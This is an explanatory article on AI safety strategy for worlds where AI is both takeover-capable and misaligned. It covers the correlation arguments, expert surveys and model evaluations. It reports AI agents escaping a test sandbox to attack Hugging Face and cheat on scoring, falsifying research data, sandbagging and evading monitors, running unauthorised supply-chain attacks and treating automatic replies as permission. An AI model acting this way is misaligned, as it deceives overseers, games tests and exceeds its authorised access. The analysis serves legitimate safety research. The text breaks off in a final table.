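# AI safety strategy for worlds where AI is both highly capable and misaligned

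## What is a hard world, and what decision does it raise?

AI safety strategy is the study of how researchers, funders and governments should spend limited effort on preventing harm from artificial intelligence. One branch deals with the possibility that AI systems will overpower humanity. To do so, an AI would need both the ability to win and goals that led it to try. Nobody knows whether either condition will hold, and the two may not be independent. Rapid progress, for instance, could make AI more powerful and also leave less time to check its goals. If the conditions share causes like this, they would tend to hold or fail together. Most of the danger would then lie in a minority of possible outcomes, and a plan for the average case could miss it.

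### Uncertainty about facts

In philosophy, a possible world is one complete way things might be, given what people know. Someone who is unsure how hard it is to give an AI the right goals can list the answers that fit the evidence, treat each as a world, and assign each a probability so that the total is 100%.

How far current methods can push AI capabilities, and how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend (alignment), are unknown but already settled, like the face of a card lying face down. This differs from luck at roulette, where each spin is independent and a player's good and bad spins partly cancel over a night. Turning the same card over ten times shows the same face each time. Similarly, if a common training method produces systems that conceal their aims, it does so for every company that uses it, so ten companies do not get ten independent chances.

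Luck still plays a part inside each world, through elections, accidents and the quirks of a single training run. So each world has its own probability of catastrophe, and the overall probability is the weighted sum:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(world) × P(catastrophe | world)

The last term is the probability of catastrophe supposing that world is the real one.

*Understanding how hard alignment is*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes measuring the difficulty of alignment as a ratio. The numerator is the number of years humanity would need to build an aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can do) if it held back until it was more than 95% confident of safety. The denominator is the number of years it would need to build AGI in the world as it is. A ratio near one means that safety adds little time, and a ratio of ten means that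 a careful developer would finish long after a careless one. The post also claims that much of the uncertainty about this ratio is "Knightian", an economists' term meaning that nobody can attach well-founded odds to it. This is a real weakness in any scheme that assigns weights to possible worlds. But funders who don't write down weights still have to set a budget, and any budget will suit some worlds better than others.

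### Misaligned, takeover-capable, hard and easy

An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Misalignment comes in degrees. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) puts about 90% probability on today's AIs doing roughly what people intend on the vast majority of inputs. If they do, he thinks there is about an 80% chance that this will stay true up to early superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than any human. He still thinks misalignment could carry more than a 10% existential risk (extinction or something about as bad and as permanent), because of what such systems might do on the remaining inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently hold large unintended goals, though he thought that rare lapses make such AIs considerably more likely. On either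 view, a good average record is weak evidence that an AI is safe, since an AI that behaves well on ordinary tasks may behave differently when it has a chance to seize control.

A takeover-capable AI is one that could overpower humanity if it tried. Whether an AI meets this threshold depends on the world's defences as well as on the AI. Better computer security, for example, raises the threshold.

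A hard world is a possible world whose facts make AI likely to be both capable of takeover and misaligned. In an easy world, the facts make both unlikely. Many possible worlds are neither, because only one of the two is likely. Some writers use "hard" more loosely, for any world where alignment is difficult. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, does so in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), where he defends keeping "substantial probability mass on the hard worlds". The stricter definition also considers whether AI is powerful enough to take over, since misalignment alone cannot lead to a takeover.

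### The four combinations

| | Not takeover-capable | Takeover-capable |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned** | Misuse; control of information by a few firms or states | People use obedient AI to seize or entrench power; upheaval faster than institutions can absorb |
| **Misaligned** | Deception, sabotage and break-ins that people can still stop | Takeover by the AI itself |

Only the bottom right cell, where AI is both highly capable and misaligned, threatens a takeover by AI. A misaligned system without enough power may try to take over but will fail, and a powerful system with the intended goals has no reason to try. Even when a system is both powerful and misaligned, a takeover is not certain, because the AI might judge the attempt too risky, or people might notice in time and shut it down.

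AI can also do harm in the other cells. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the outside investigators METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and to cheat on it. Nobody had asked them to do this, so the behaviour belongs in the misaligned row, but breaking into one company takes far less capability than overpowering humanity.

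Aligned AI still poses dangers, which come from the people who direct it. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers talk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he names "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger, because people will get most of their information through AI. This danger doesn't require superhuman AI, but the stakes rise as AI becomes more capable. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that solving alignment would still leave a disorienting range of developments to prepare for. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024) describes a race to the bottom, in which companies knowingly hand decisions to systems with crude targets because their competitors do the same. The systems pursue exactly the targets they were given, so the failure comes from human choices. It matters most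 where alignment is easy and deceptive AI is less of a worry.

### Difficulty and competence

"Hard" describes the problem humanity faces, not the outcome. Joe Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) draws this distinction with two terms. The "problem profile" is the set of technical facts, fixed by nature, that bear on alignment, such as which kinds of training lead an AI to scheme by default, or how much commercial advantage a company loses by keeping its AI's reasoning legible to humans. The "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles that civilisation would survive, which is largely up to people. The chance of avoiding failure is the probability of each problem profile times the probability of coping with it, summed over all problem profiles.

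In Carlsmith's model, competence rests on three abilities. Safety progress lets developers build more powerful AI without losing control of it. Risk evaluation lets them judge how close they are to the limit of what they can build safely. Capability restraint lets them, or their governments, stop before that limit. A civilisation strong in all three could avoid failure in a hard world, though it might have to give up some of the benefits of superintelligence, which Carlsmith calls "costly non-failure". A careless civilisation could fail even where the problem was modest. Hubinger likewise thinks failure is possible, and would be "particularly embarrassing", at the easy end of the range, though he does not expect it there.

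A world's hardness is best judged by what AI would become if developers carried on as they are. If governments in a hard world halt development and no takeover-capable AI appears, it is clearer to say that people responded well to a hard world than that the world became easy. Carlsmith also warns that a single scale of hardness loses information, because two equally hard problems may need different remedies. For example, research on reading an AI's internal workings might solve one and do nothing for the other.

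The same distinction explains why a person's estimate of catastrophe is a poor guide to how hard they think alignment is. Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the chance of extinction within three years at 70%, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, believes that political will for international coordination and heavy spending on safety could bring the risk from misalignment down to 7%, and calls risk "very elastic to how much people try". The forecasts assume very different degrees of competence in responding to the risk, so they could differ widely even if the two men agreed on every technical fact.

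### How far apart the estimates are

In 2026, some informed people think alignment is nearly solved, while others think it is beyond current methods. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thinks existing strategies will be enough. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". Hubinger thinks it may still be as hard as the Apollo programme, and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects superintelligence built with current methods to go "catastrophically wrong".

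Surveys of AI risk show a similar spread, though their estimates reflect both how hard the problem is and how competently people will handle it. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked published AI researchers about the chance of human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of power. The median answer was 10%, and the middle half ran from 1% to 25%, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* Only about a tenth of those invited responded, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) notes that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (February 2026) found a median of 25% among 59 people at the centre of the safety field, with answers from 5% to 95%. Their higher median is unsurprising, since they chose to work on the danger.

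Individuals also revise their estimates by large amounts. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research. Leike is optimistic, but he points out that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because current models are not really superhuman. Success with them is weak evidence about the systems that could threaten a takeover.

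### Three worlds to prepare for

A funder or researcher who accepts this much uncertainty has to choose which world to prepare for. They could choose the likeliest world, the one that holds most of the risk, or the one where effort changes most, and these can be three different worlds. A world's risk is its weight times its probability of catastrophe. How much effort changes depends on leverage, which is how far one more unit of effort lowers the probability of catastrophe in that world.

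Suppose a town lies on a river that seldom floods badly. In a typical century, 80 years bring nothing worse than wet cellars, which cost £100,000 a year. Another 15 years bring floods that cost £4 million a year, and the remaining 5 bring disasters that cost £20 million a year. Quiet years are the most likely, but they account for only £8 million of the century's damage. The moderate floods account for £60 million and the disasters for £100 million, about 60% of the total.

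The town can afford one project. New drains would keep the cellars dry and save £8 million. A low embankment would hold back every middling flood and save £60 million, but in a disaster year the river would flow over it and do full damage. An evacuation scheme would save a tenth of the losses in disaster years, or £10 million. The embankment is the best choice, even though middling years are neither the most likely nor the most costly. If the evacuation scheme could save seven tenths of the disaster losses, it would be worth £70 million, and the town should choose it instead. To decide, the town needs to know both how much damage each kind of year causes and how much of it each project would prevent.

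The town's residents live through all hundred years and can repair and learn after each flood. AI developers can't do this, because only one possible world is real and a takeover would leave nobody to rebuild. A closer analogy is a hundred towns, one for each year, with planners who can't tell which one they live in.

People who set priorities in AI safety already disagree along these lines. In the survey of safety leaders, the average response leaned slightly towards putting less effort into addressing misaligned AI takeover, but respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more, and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. By contrast, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on humans using AI to seize power, a danger that remains even if alignment goes well. One commenter objected that the organisers had drawn on a cluster of like-minded people who represent perhaps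 30% of thinking on the subject, so the averages are weak evidence about the field at large. The split between early and late forecasts is more useful, because it suggests that priorities depend on the kind of world people expect.

Carlsmith proposes raising civilisation's competence wherever extra effort has the highest expected value. He is disturbed by how many approaches seem to amount to "if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die", and thinks it is well worth trying to succeed in hard worlds. But he does not want planners to fixate on the worst case they can imagine. A field that insisted on provably safe AI might neglect more modest measures that work. A government that prepared for the day when anyone could turn an old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence might end up with a coercive, centralised world regime, which would cause many harms itself.

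## Why would high capability and misalignment occur together?

A hard world requires both high capability and misalignment, so hard worlds are more probable if the two tend to occur together. Writers on AI risk make three different claims about this. The claims sound alike, and people often cite evidence for one as though it supported another.

### Worlds, people and models

The claim that matters directly for strategy is about possible worlds. It is that AI is more likely to be misaligned in worlds where it becomes takeover-capable than in possible worlds generally. If C stands for "AI becomes takeover-capable" and M for "AI is misaligned", the claim is:

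P(M | C) > P(M)

The left side is the probability of misalignment given that AI becomes takeover-capable. Anyone who accepts the inequality should worry more about misalignment if they learn that AI will be very powerful. It follows that learning AI will be misaligned should also raise their estimate of how powerful it will be.

A separate claim is that people who expect very powerful AI also tend to expect misaligned AI. Another is that, among the models companies have built so far, the more capable ones misbehave more.

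Researchers can observe only one world, so they cannot measure the correlation between high capability and misalignment across possible worlds. Surveys of people's beliefs and laboratory tests of models often serve as substitutes, but either can mislead.

Suppose two geologists survey a hill. One thinks the rock is volcanic and gives copper a 90% chance and silver a 90% chance. The other thinks it isn't volcanic and gives each a 10% chance. Each treats the two metals as independent, given their view of the rock. So neither thinks copper and silver are correlated, even though the geologist who gives copper a higher chance also gives silver a higher chance.

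If the owner of the hill trusts both geologists equally, she should put 50% on each metal. But she should put 41% on finding both, which is the average of their 81% and 1%, rather than the 25% she would get by treating the metals as independent. This is because she is unsure about the rock, and the rock affects both metals. Disagreement between experts can therefore support a correlation across worlds, provided they disagree about some fact that affects both properties and don't just differ in how optimistic they are.

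If newer, more capable AI models behave better than older ones, it doesn't follow that capability makes alignment easier. A new model may behave better because its developers tried harder, even if its greater capability made their job more difficult. Similarly, cars became both faster and safer during the twentieth century because engineers worked on both speed and safety, not because speed makes crashes less deadly. The trend across models would be evidence about whether high capability and misalignment occur together only if it showed how capability affects alignment when developers' effort stays the same.

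### Causes that would raise both

If the correlation across worlds is real, something must produce it. One candidate comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argues that an AI's capabilities generalise further than its alignment does. The argument has four steps:

1. Very different training tasks teach an AI many of the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. Those lessons also work in fields the training never covered. An AI that learned them well enough could master physics or bioengineering without practising either, much as humans reached the Moon without having evolved to build rockets.
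2. Nothing comparable pulls the AI towards its developers' goals. Clear thinking is useful for almost any goal, so an AI can become a much better thinker without its goals becoming any closer to the intended ones.
3. Good behaviour from training may therefore fail to carry over when the skills do. Evolution got early humans to reproduce by giving them hunger and sexual desire. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they didn't start to pursue it for its own sake. They invented contraception.
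4. Greater competence can also break good habits that the AI already had. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the AI off, so a capable AI has a reason to override its training to accept shutdown.

Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for the moment when AI becomes very powerful and its alignment breaks. It is unknown whether training tends to lead to general competence but not to good goals. If it does, AI gains power and loses alignment at about the same time. If skills instead stay close to the tasks AI was trained on, AI is weaker and seldom ends up in situations where its good behaviour would fail. How training generalises is therefore a shared cause that raises or lowers capability and misalignment together.

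The argument relies heavily on a single case, human evolution. Unlike natural selection, which had no foresight with which to adjust for contraception, AI developers can anticipate problems and change their methods. Soares acknowledges this difference but doesn't think current proposals take enough advantage of it. His view is also hard to test in advance, because he expects AI systems to score better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, creating a false sense of security. He says he would change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined the model, or if AIs passed certain thresholds of ability without the turn. But he can't specify those thresholds and only hopes to recognise them, so sceptics and believers could see the same good results without either group changing its mind.

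A sudden jump in capability would be a shared cause of both, even if Soares is wrong about how goals generalise. An AI's power over the world depends on how it compares with the systems others have. If AI improves gradually, rival companies, governments and security teams will have systems almost as good as the best one to use for defence, but after a jump they won't. Developers would also have to rely on alignment methods they had tested only on a much weaker system, with nothing in between to learn from. Soares thinks a jump is likely because what animals could do, such as how fast and how high they could travel, increased sharply when humans arrived. Critics reply that natural selection wasn't an intelligent designer, or that humans were set apart by culture, which would already be in place for AI systems.

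Rapid progress could also come from AIs doing most of the work of AI research, which may let the field make several years of progress in a few months. AIs would become more capable, and the people checking each system's goals would have less time to run experiments, notice surprises and persuade anyone to act on them. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives one researcher's rough guesses for how the risk would grow if developers made no special effort against hidden misalignment. AIs that tripled the pace of AI research would pose a danger about as bad as a 0.25% chance of takeover. The equivalent figure would be about 5% for AIs that sped research up tenfold, and about 25% for AIs just able to take over the research completely. If progress were fast, this hundredfold increase could happen in a short time.

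In the same post, Ryan Greenblatt gives three reasons why risk rises with capability. The only one about the AI's goals is that more capable AIs will probably do more of their reasoning in ways people can't read. An AI that can plan without leaving a trace can deceive its developers, who are then less likely to notice the deception and train it away. Greenblatt also expects future capability to come increasingly from sources that make misalignment more likely, such as long periods of reinforcement learning (training by reward for success) on lengthy tasks.

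His other reasons concern what a misaligned AI could do. Companies will give more capable AIs more work, more access and less supervision, and such AIs will be better at escaping control and gaining power. Both points would be true even if capability and misalignment were independent. They are reasons to think that capability makes a misaligned AI more dangerous, but not that it makes an AI more likely to be misaligned. Of his reasons, only the one about unreadable reasoning could support a correlation between capability and misalignment across worlds.

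Recent evidence supports part of that point. Before answering, many models write working notes, called a chain of thought, which developers monitor for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more without written notes than earlier models could. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found signs that the length of task Astra can manage this way had grown about tenfold. Astra is also better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what its notes contain, and it sometimes succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

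So unreadable reasoning grew alongside capability in at least one generation of models. If a similar model had bad goals, its developers would be less likely to find out, though this doesn't show that Astra has worse goals than Sol. Greenblatt already uses a correlation across worlds to decide what to work on. He thinks worlds in which AI reasoning stays readable are generally much safer, so he gives them less attention when he thinks about countermeasures.

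### Causes that would pull them apart

Capability can also make misalignment less likely. A more capable model is better at working out what people mean, and some misbehaviour comes from misunderstanding. OpenAI attributes much of its coding agents' misbehaviour to over-eagerness and to reading instructions too permissively, so that they treat any action as allowed unless it is clearly forbidden. Better judgement about what a user would object to ought to reduce this. Soares would answer that a model can know what people want without wanting it itself, just as people who understand evolution still use contraception.

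Poor alignment can also hold back capability. Customers won't pay much for an agent that ignores them, so if AI proved very difficult to steer, investors might lose interest before it became dangerous. Capability and misalignment would then be negatively correlated, with the worst alignment problems in worlds where AI stays weak. But this reasoning applies only to misalignment that customers notice, and an AI that behaved well until it had a chance to seize power would sell as well as an aligned one.

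Capable AIs might also help with alignment research. When AISI tested Astra in a simulated AI company, it found no case of the model sabotaging safety research unprompted, and very few refusals to help. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, gave models a simulated research task in which they could falsify the data. Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. If the models would behave the same way in real research, the speed-up that leaves people short of time might also produce most of the alignment work they need.

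Help from automated researchers is least reliable where it matters most. In an easy world they try to find and report the truth, but in a hard world some may deliberately avoid solving alignment, and their poor work could look like an honest failure. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform on tests, could do so without its monitors noticing. Nothing suggests that it does this unprompted, but the result means that developers couldn't count on catching a model that did.

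Finally, powerful models may frighten people into caution. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its safety rules, meaning roughly that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rules then required OpenAI to guard against criminal use of the model and unauthorised actions by the model itself. The company encrypted the model's files, monitored all the model's tool use, tested its alignment before letting employees use it, and paused any work that didn't meet the new standard. Greenblatt expects more of this caution because he thinks AIs will be so obviously powerful before the largest risks arrive that convincing people of the danger will become much easier.

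Caution of this kind lowers the chance of catastrophe in a hard world and may give alignment researchers more time, though it doesn't make the world an easy one. It also depends on people having some warning. If capability rises in visible steps, each step can prompt stronger safeguards. But a sudden jump, or a few months of automated research, could take AI past the dangerous point before anyone had reacted to the previous step.

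Most of the causes that would make capability and misalignment less likely to occur together depend on conditions that the shared causes, which raise both, tend to remove. AI systems that do research help only if they are already aligned, market discipline works only if faults are visible, and caution works only if progress is gradual. This is a reason to expect a positive correlation on balance, though the balance is a matter of judgement. Someone who thinks AI will improve steadily, with reasoning that people can read, could reasonably conclude that capability and misalignment are nearly independent, or even negatively correlated.

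### Do people who expect one expect the other?

A report by Joe Carlsmith broke the route to an AI catastrophe into six stages, including that it becomes possible to build advanced AI by 2070, that alignment proves hard, that deployed systems seek power, and that they succeed. Several reviewers then gave their own probability for each stage, assuming the earlier ones had happened. A 2023 calculation compared these estimates using log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), which spreads out probabilities close to 0% and 100%. Across the reviewers, 13 of the 15 possible pairs of stages were positively correlated. If the sign of each correlation were an independent coin toss, at least 13 would be positive only about 0.4% of the time.

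The person who did the calculation advised readers to put almost no trust in it. The pairs aren't independent, because they involve the same reviewers and each stage appears in five of them. A result that would be unlikely by chance also doesn't make the favoured explanation equally likely to be true. The author doubted that the essay would have included the figure if it had supported the opposite conclusion. The calculation also left out one anonymous reviewer and filled in five stages for Soares, another reviewer, by dividing combined figures of 95% evenly among them. This makes his values uniformly high, and one reviewer who is high on everything can make many correlations positive.

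One plausible explanation for the correlations is that a single belief can raise a reviewer's estimates for several stages. A reviewer who expects sudden jumps in AI capability has reason to think both that alignment will be hard and that a takeover attempt would succeed. A reviewer who thinks commercial incentives overpower caution has reason to expect companies both to build advanced AI and to release it in dangerous conditions. But pessimism would produce the same pattern, so the correlations alone don't show which explanation is right. They also don't show that any reviewer ignored the connection between stages, which would make the product of the estimates wrong, because each estimate takes the earlier stages as given.

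In a better-designed study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 to find out why they disagreed about AI risk. Eleven were worried about AI, and eleven, including nine "superforecasters" (people with excellent records at prediction), were sceptical. After eight weeks of reading and arguing, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

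The worried group and the sceptics both thought that AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. Expecting this kind of capability therefore didn't go with expecting catastrophe. But an AI could do office work better than people and still be unable to defeat them. The groups disagreed about how long it would take AI to become far better than humans at everything, whether killing everyone would still be difficult then, and how often AIs would develop dangerous goals. The median date by which participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

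The worried group gave higher estimates for both takeover capability and misalignment, which fits the claim about people. But the study's design weakens this support, because the organisers chose participants for their disagreement about the total risk. Someone whose total estimate is very high usually has to be high on both components, and someone whose total is very low can be low on both. Choosing people from the two ends would therefore produce a correlation between the components even if forecasters as a whole showed none.

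The groups also differed in how they think. The worried participants were readier to trust arguments with several steps, and the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Either habit could shift all of a person's estimates about AI without reflecting any knowledge of AI in particular. The researchers didn't measure how their forecasting questions related to one another, but they presumed that the questions were not independent. For example, they thought AI was more likely to be able to write and deploy other AIs by itself in worlds where evaluators find power-seeking in AI. They left this correlation across worlds as a question for future research.

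Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and found two clusters of belief. In the first, AI is a controllable tool. Respondents who agreed that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to agree that people can simply switch off a misbehaving AI, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

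These beliefs are mainly about control and danger. Comparing professions is the most useful way to see whether they go with beliefs about capability. Safety researchers thought AI would be both more capable and harder to control than other academics and people in industry did. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 3.57 on the statement that existing methods can produce AGI, compared with 2.40 for other academics and 2.29 for people in industry. On the statement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, the averages were 1.29, 2.93 and 2.71 respectively. The groups differed less on whether advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives, with averages of 3.71, 3.35 and 3.36.

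About 10% of the 1,090 people Field invited took part. Only about a tenth of the participants were safety researchers, so each average for that group rests on roughly ten people, most of them from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. Participants who knew more of the field's vocabulary were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AIs that outperform their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn the AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that unfamiliarity with the research explains some of the scepticism, but worry could just as well lead people to read the research. The survey shows that these opinions tend to occur together, but not whether facts about AI are the reason.

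### Have more capable models misbehaved more?

Successive OpenAI models make a good test because they differ greatly in ability. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences, without planting a way in, and asked models to take control of part of it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The result leaves little doubt about which models are more capable, though it doesn't mean that they could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, because no human defenders were watching.

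OpenAI nevertheless describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, and most of the published comparisons support this. The rows in the table below come from OpenAI, except the last, which comes from an AISI test reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A supply-chain attack is an attempt to tamper with software that other people's systems rely on.

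| Behaviour in tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automated safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a decoy outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused harmful side effects in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
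| Completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI designed the decoy test after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The test gave models extremely difficult cybersecurity problems and left a shortcut on a system they had no permission to attack. Astra never took the shortcut. OpenAI says it had penalised cheating in general but had not trained Astra on such decoys. It also says it built the reviewer and barrier tests only after Astra's training was complete. So the better behaviour carried over to some new situations.

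OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its own employees' coding work and had each model produce the next step. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, and 73 of Sol's. However, it flagged Astra more often for searching for passwords and other credentials. Astra's notes also mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags after excluding every case where either model mentioned a possible test. But a model could suspect a test without writing it down, and Apollo warned that its own low figures for Astra were not substantial evidence either way.

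The supply-chain test points in the opposite direction. AISI gave the models difficult security problems along with a record of failed attempts, and made internet access appear to be available by accident. It did not ask for any attacks. GPT-5.5 completed none, Sol completed them in 6.3% of runs, and Astra in 29.2%. AISI concluded that Astra carries out such activity in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models.

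Part of this rise may come from ability, since completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and failed attempts don't count. Astra is much better than Sol at breaking into systems, so its completion rate could have risen even if it was no more willing to try. Ability probably isn't the whole explanation, because AISI also saw Astra engage more often in a range of unauthorised activity, including deceiving software developers with fake identities. To separate ability from willingness, evaluators would need to count attempts by models of different skill, including attempts that had no chance of succeeding.

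In early results that OpenAI published, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. This suggests that most of the misbehaviour came from gaps in the instructions and little from a settled aim to attack. Astra also asked for permission in many runs, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It then sometimes treated an automatic reply as approval, even when it had recognised in its notes that the reply was automatic. This is hard to place on a single scale from worse to better behaved, because a model that asks for permission and then acts without a real answer has learned part of what its developers wanted.

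Other tests show no clear trend. In July 2026 AISI reported how often five models cheated on its cybersecurity tasks. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview cheated in 9.1% and 7.8%. Cheating remained common across the OpenAI models but didn't steadily increase, while completed supply-chain attacks rose from none to 6.3% between GPT-5.5 and Sol.

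It is harder still to infer a trend from real incidents. AISI reviewed 122 runs of one of its own evaluations and found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them over 43 runs, and Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. The two models come from different companies, so differences in training could explain the gap as easily as differences in capability. Anthropic searched its records and confirmed four incidents in which Claude had reached real systems during tests. All four happened in evaluations built by the same partner, which had told Claude that it was in a simulation and then connected it to the internet by mistake. Incidents like these depend on how much access people give AI agents, and companies give more access to more capable ones. The number of incidents could therefore rise even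 if the models' goals stayed the same or improved.

Taken together, the tests don't support the claim that more capable models misbehave more, but they don't refute a correlation across worlds either. OpenAI changed its training data and grading methods between Sol and Astra to improve alignment, so the comparison shows the combined effect of greater capability and extra effort. It is good evidence that such effort can outweigh any harmful effect of capability at the current level. The argument from shared causes applies most strongly to systems able to overpower humanity, and neither Sol nor Astra is thought to be one.

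The next model in the series showed that the improvement was not guaranteed to continue. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to doubts about whether existing safeguards would suffice for future models, and Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Neither account gives failure rates, so it is unclear whether GPT-6.1 behaved worse than GPT-6 or OpenAI had become stricter after a summer of incidents. The decision is also an example of a developer becoming more careful because its model was capable. By December, however, AISI was testing GPT-6.2, which broke into the simulated network in about a third of the time GPT-6 had needed.

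## What goes wrong when the estimates are averaged or multiplied separately?

Someone who gives AI a 35% chance of becoming takeover-capable and a 35% chance of being misaligned might multiply the two figures to find the chance of both. If the two properties tend to occur in the same worlds, the result will be too low. Multiplying the average risk by a project's average effect is a similar shortcut, and it can do more damage because it can send money to the wrong project.

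### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to make the arithmetic easy. Suppose there is a 25% chance that we live in a hard world, where AI has an 80% chance of becoming takeover-capable and an 80% chance of being misaligned. Otherwise we live in an easy world, where each of those chances is 20%. Within each kind of world, the two properties are independent, and a catastrophe happens if and only if AI has both.

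| Invented example | Hard worlds | Easy worlds | All worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this kind of world | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Chance that AI is takeover-capable | 80% | 20% | 35% |
| Chance that AI is misaligned | 80% | 20% | 35% |
| Chance of both (catastrophe) | 64% | 4% | 19% |
| Contribution to the total risk | 16 points | 3 points | 19 points |

Multiplying 35% by 35% gives about 12%. But the true chance of catastrophe is the weighted sum over the two kinds of world:

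0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.19

So the shortcut understates the risk by more than a third. It also doesn't show that the hard worlds account for 16 of the 19 percentage points of risk, or 84%, although they have only a quarter of the probability.

Multiplication gives the right answer if the second number is the probability of misalignment given that AI becomes takeover-capable. Hard worlds account for 20 of the 35 percentage points of probability that AI becomes takeover-capable. Learning that AI will become takeover-capable therefore raises the probability of a hard world from 25% to 57%, and the probability of misalignment from 35% to 54%. The probability that AI is both takeover-capable and misaligned is then 35% times 54%, or 19%.

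Correlation also makes the best outcome more likely. The chance that AI has neither property is 49% in the example, compared with 42% if the two were independent.

A negative correlation would have the opposite effect. Suppose the two averages stay at 35%, but the chance of misalignment is 20% in the worlds where capable AI is likely and 40% in the others. The chance of both falls to 10%, so multiplying the averages would overstate the risk.

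### Two research agendas

Now suppose a funder can pay for one of two hypothetical research agendas. Agenda X removes 50% of the risk in easy worlds and none in hard ones. It might consist of checks that catch ordinary training mistakes but don't work against an AI that hides its aims. Agenda Y removes 15% of the risk in hard worlds and none in easy ones.

A funder who multiplies the averages would estimate that X lowers the risk by 7.1 percentage points, because X removes 37.5% of the risk on average and the average risk is 19%. The same method gives 0.7 points for Y, which removes 3.75% of the risk on average, so X looks ten times as good.

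But the easy worlds hold only 3 points of risk in total, so X can't remove 7.1. It removes half of the 3 points, or 1.5. Y removes 15% of the 16 points in the hard worlds, or 2.4, so it is the better choice. Y would beat X as long as it removed more than about 9.4% of the risk in the hard worlds.

A standard formula explains the reversal. Let R be the risk in a world and L the fraction of it that an agenda removes there. Write E for an average over worlds, weighted by their probability. Then:

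E[RL] = E[R] × E[L] + Cov(R, L)

The left side is the true reduction in risk. The last term, the covariance, measures whether an agenda tends to remove a larger fraction of the risk in worlds where the risk is higher. It is the average, across worlds, of R's deviation from its average multiplied by L's deviation from its average. The formula follows from writing R and L as their averages plus their deviations, multiplying out, and averaging. The deviations average zero, so the terms that contain only one of them disappear.

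| Invented example | Average risk × average effect | Covariance | True reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
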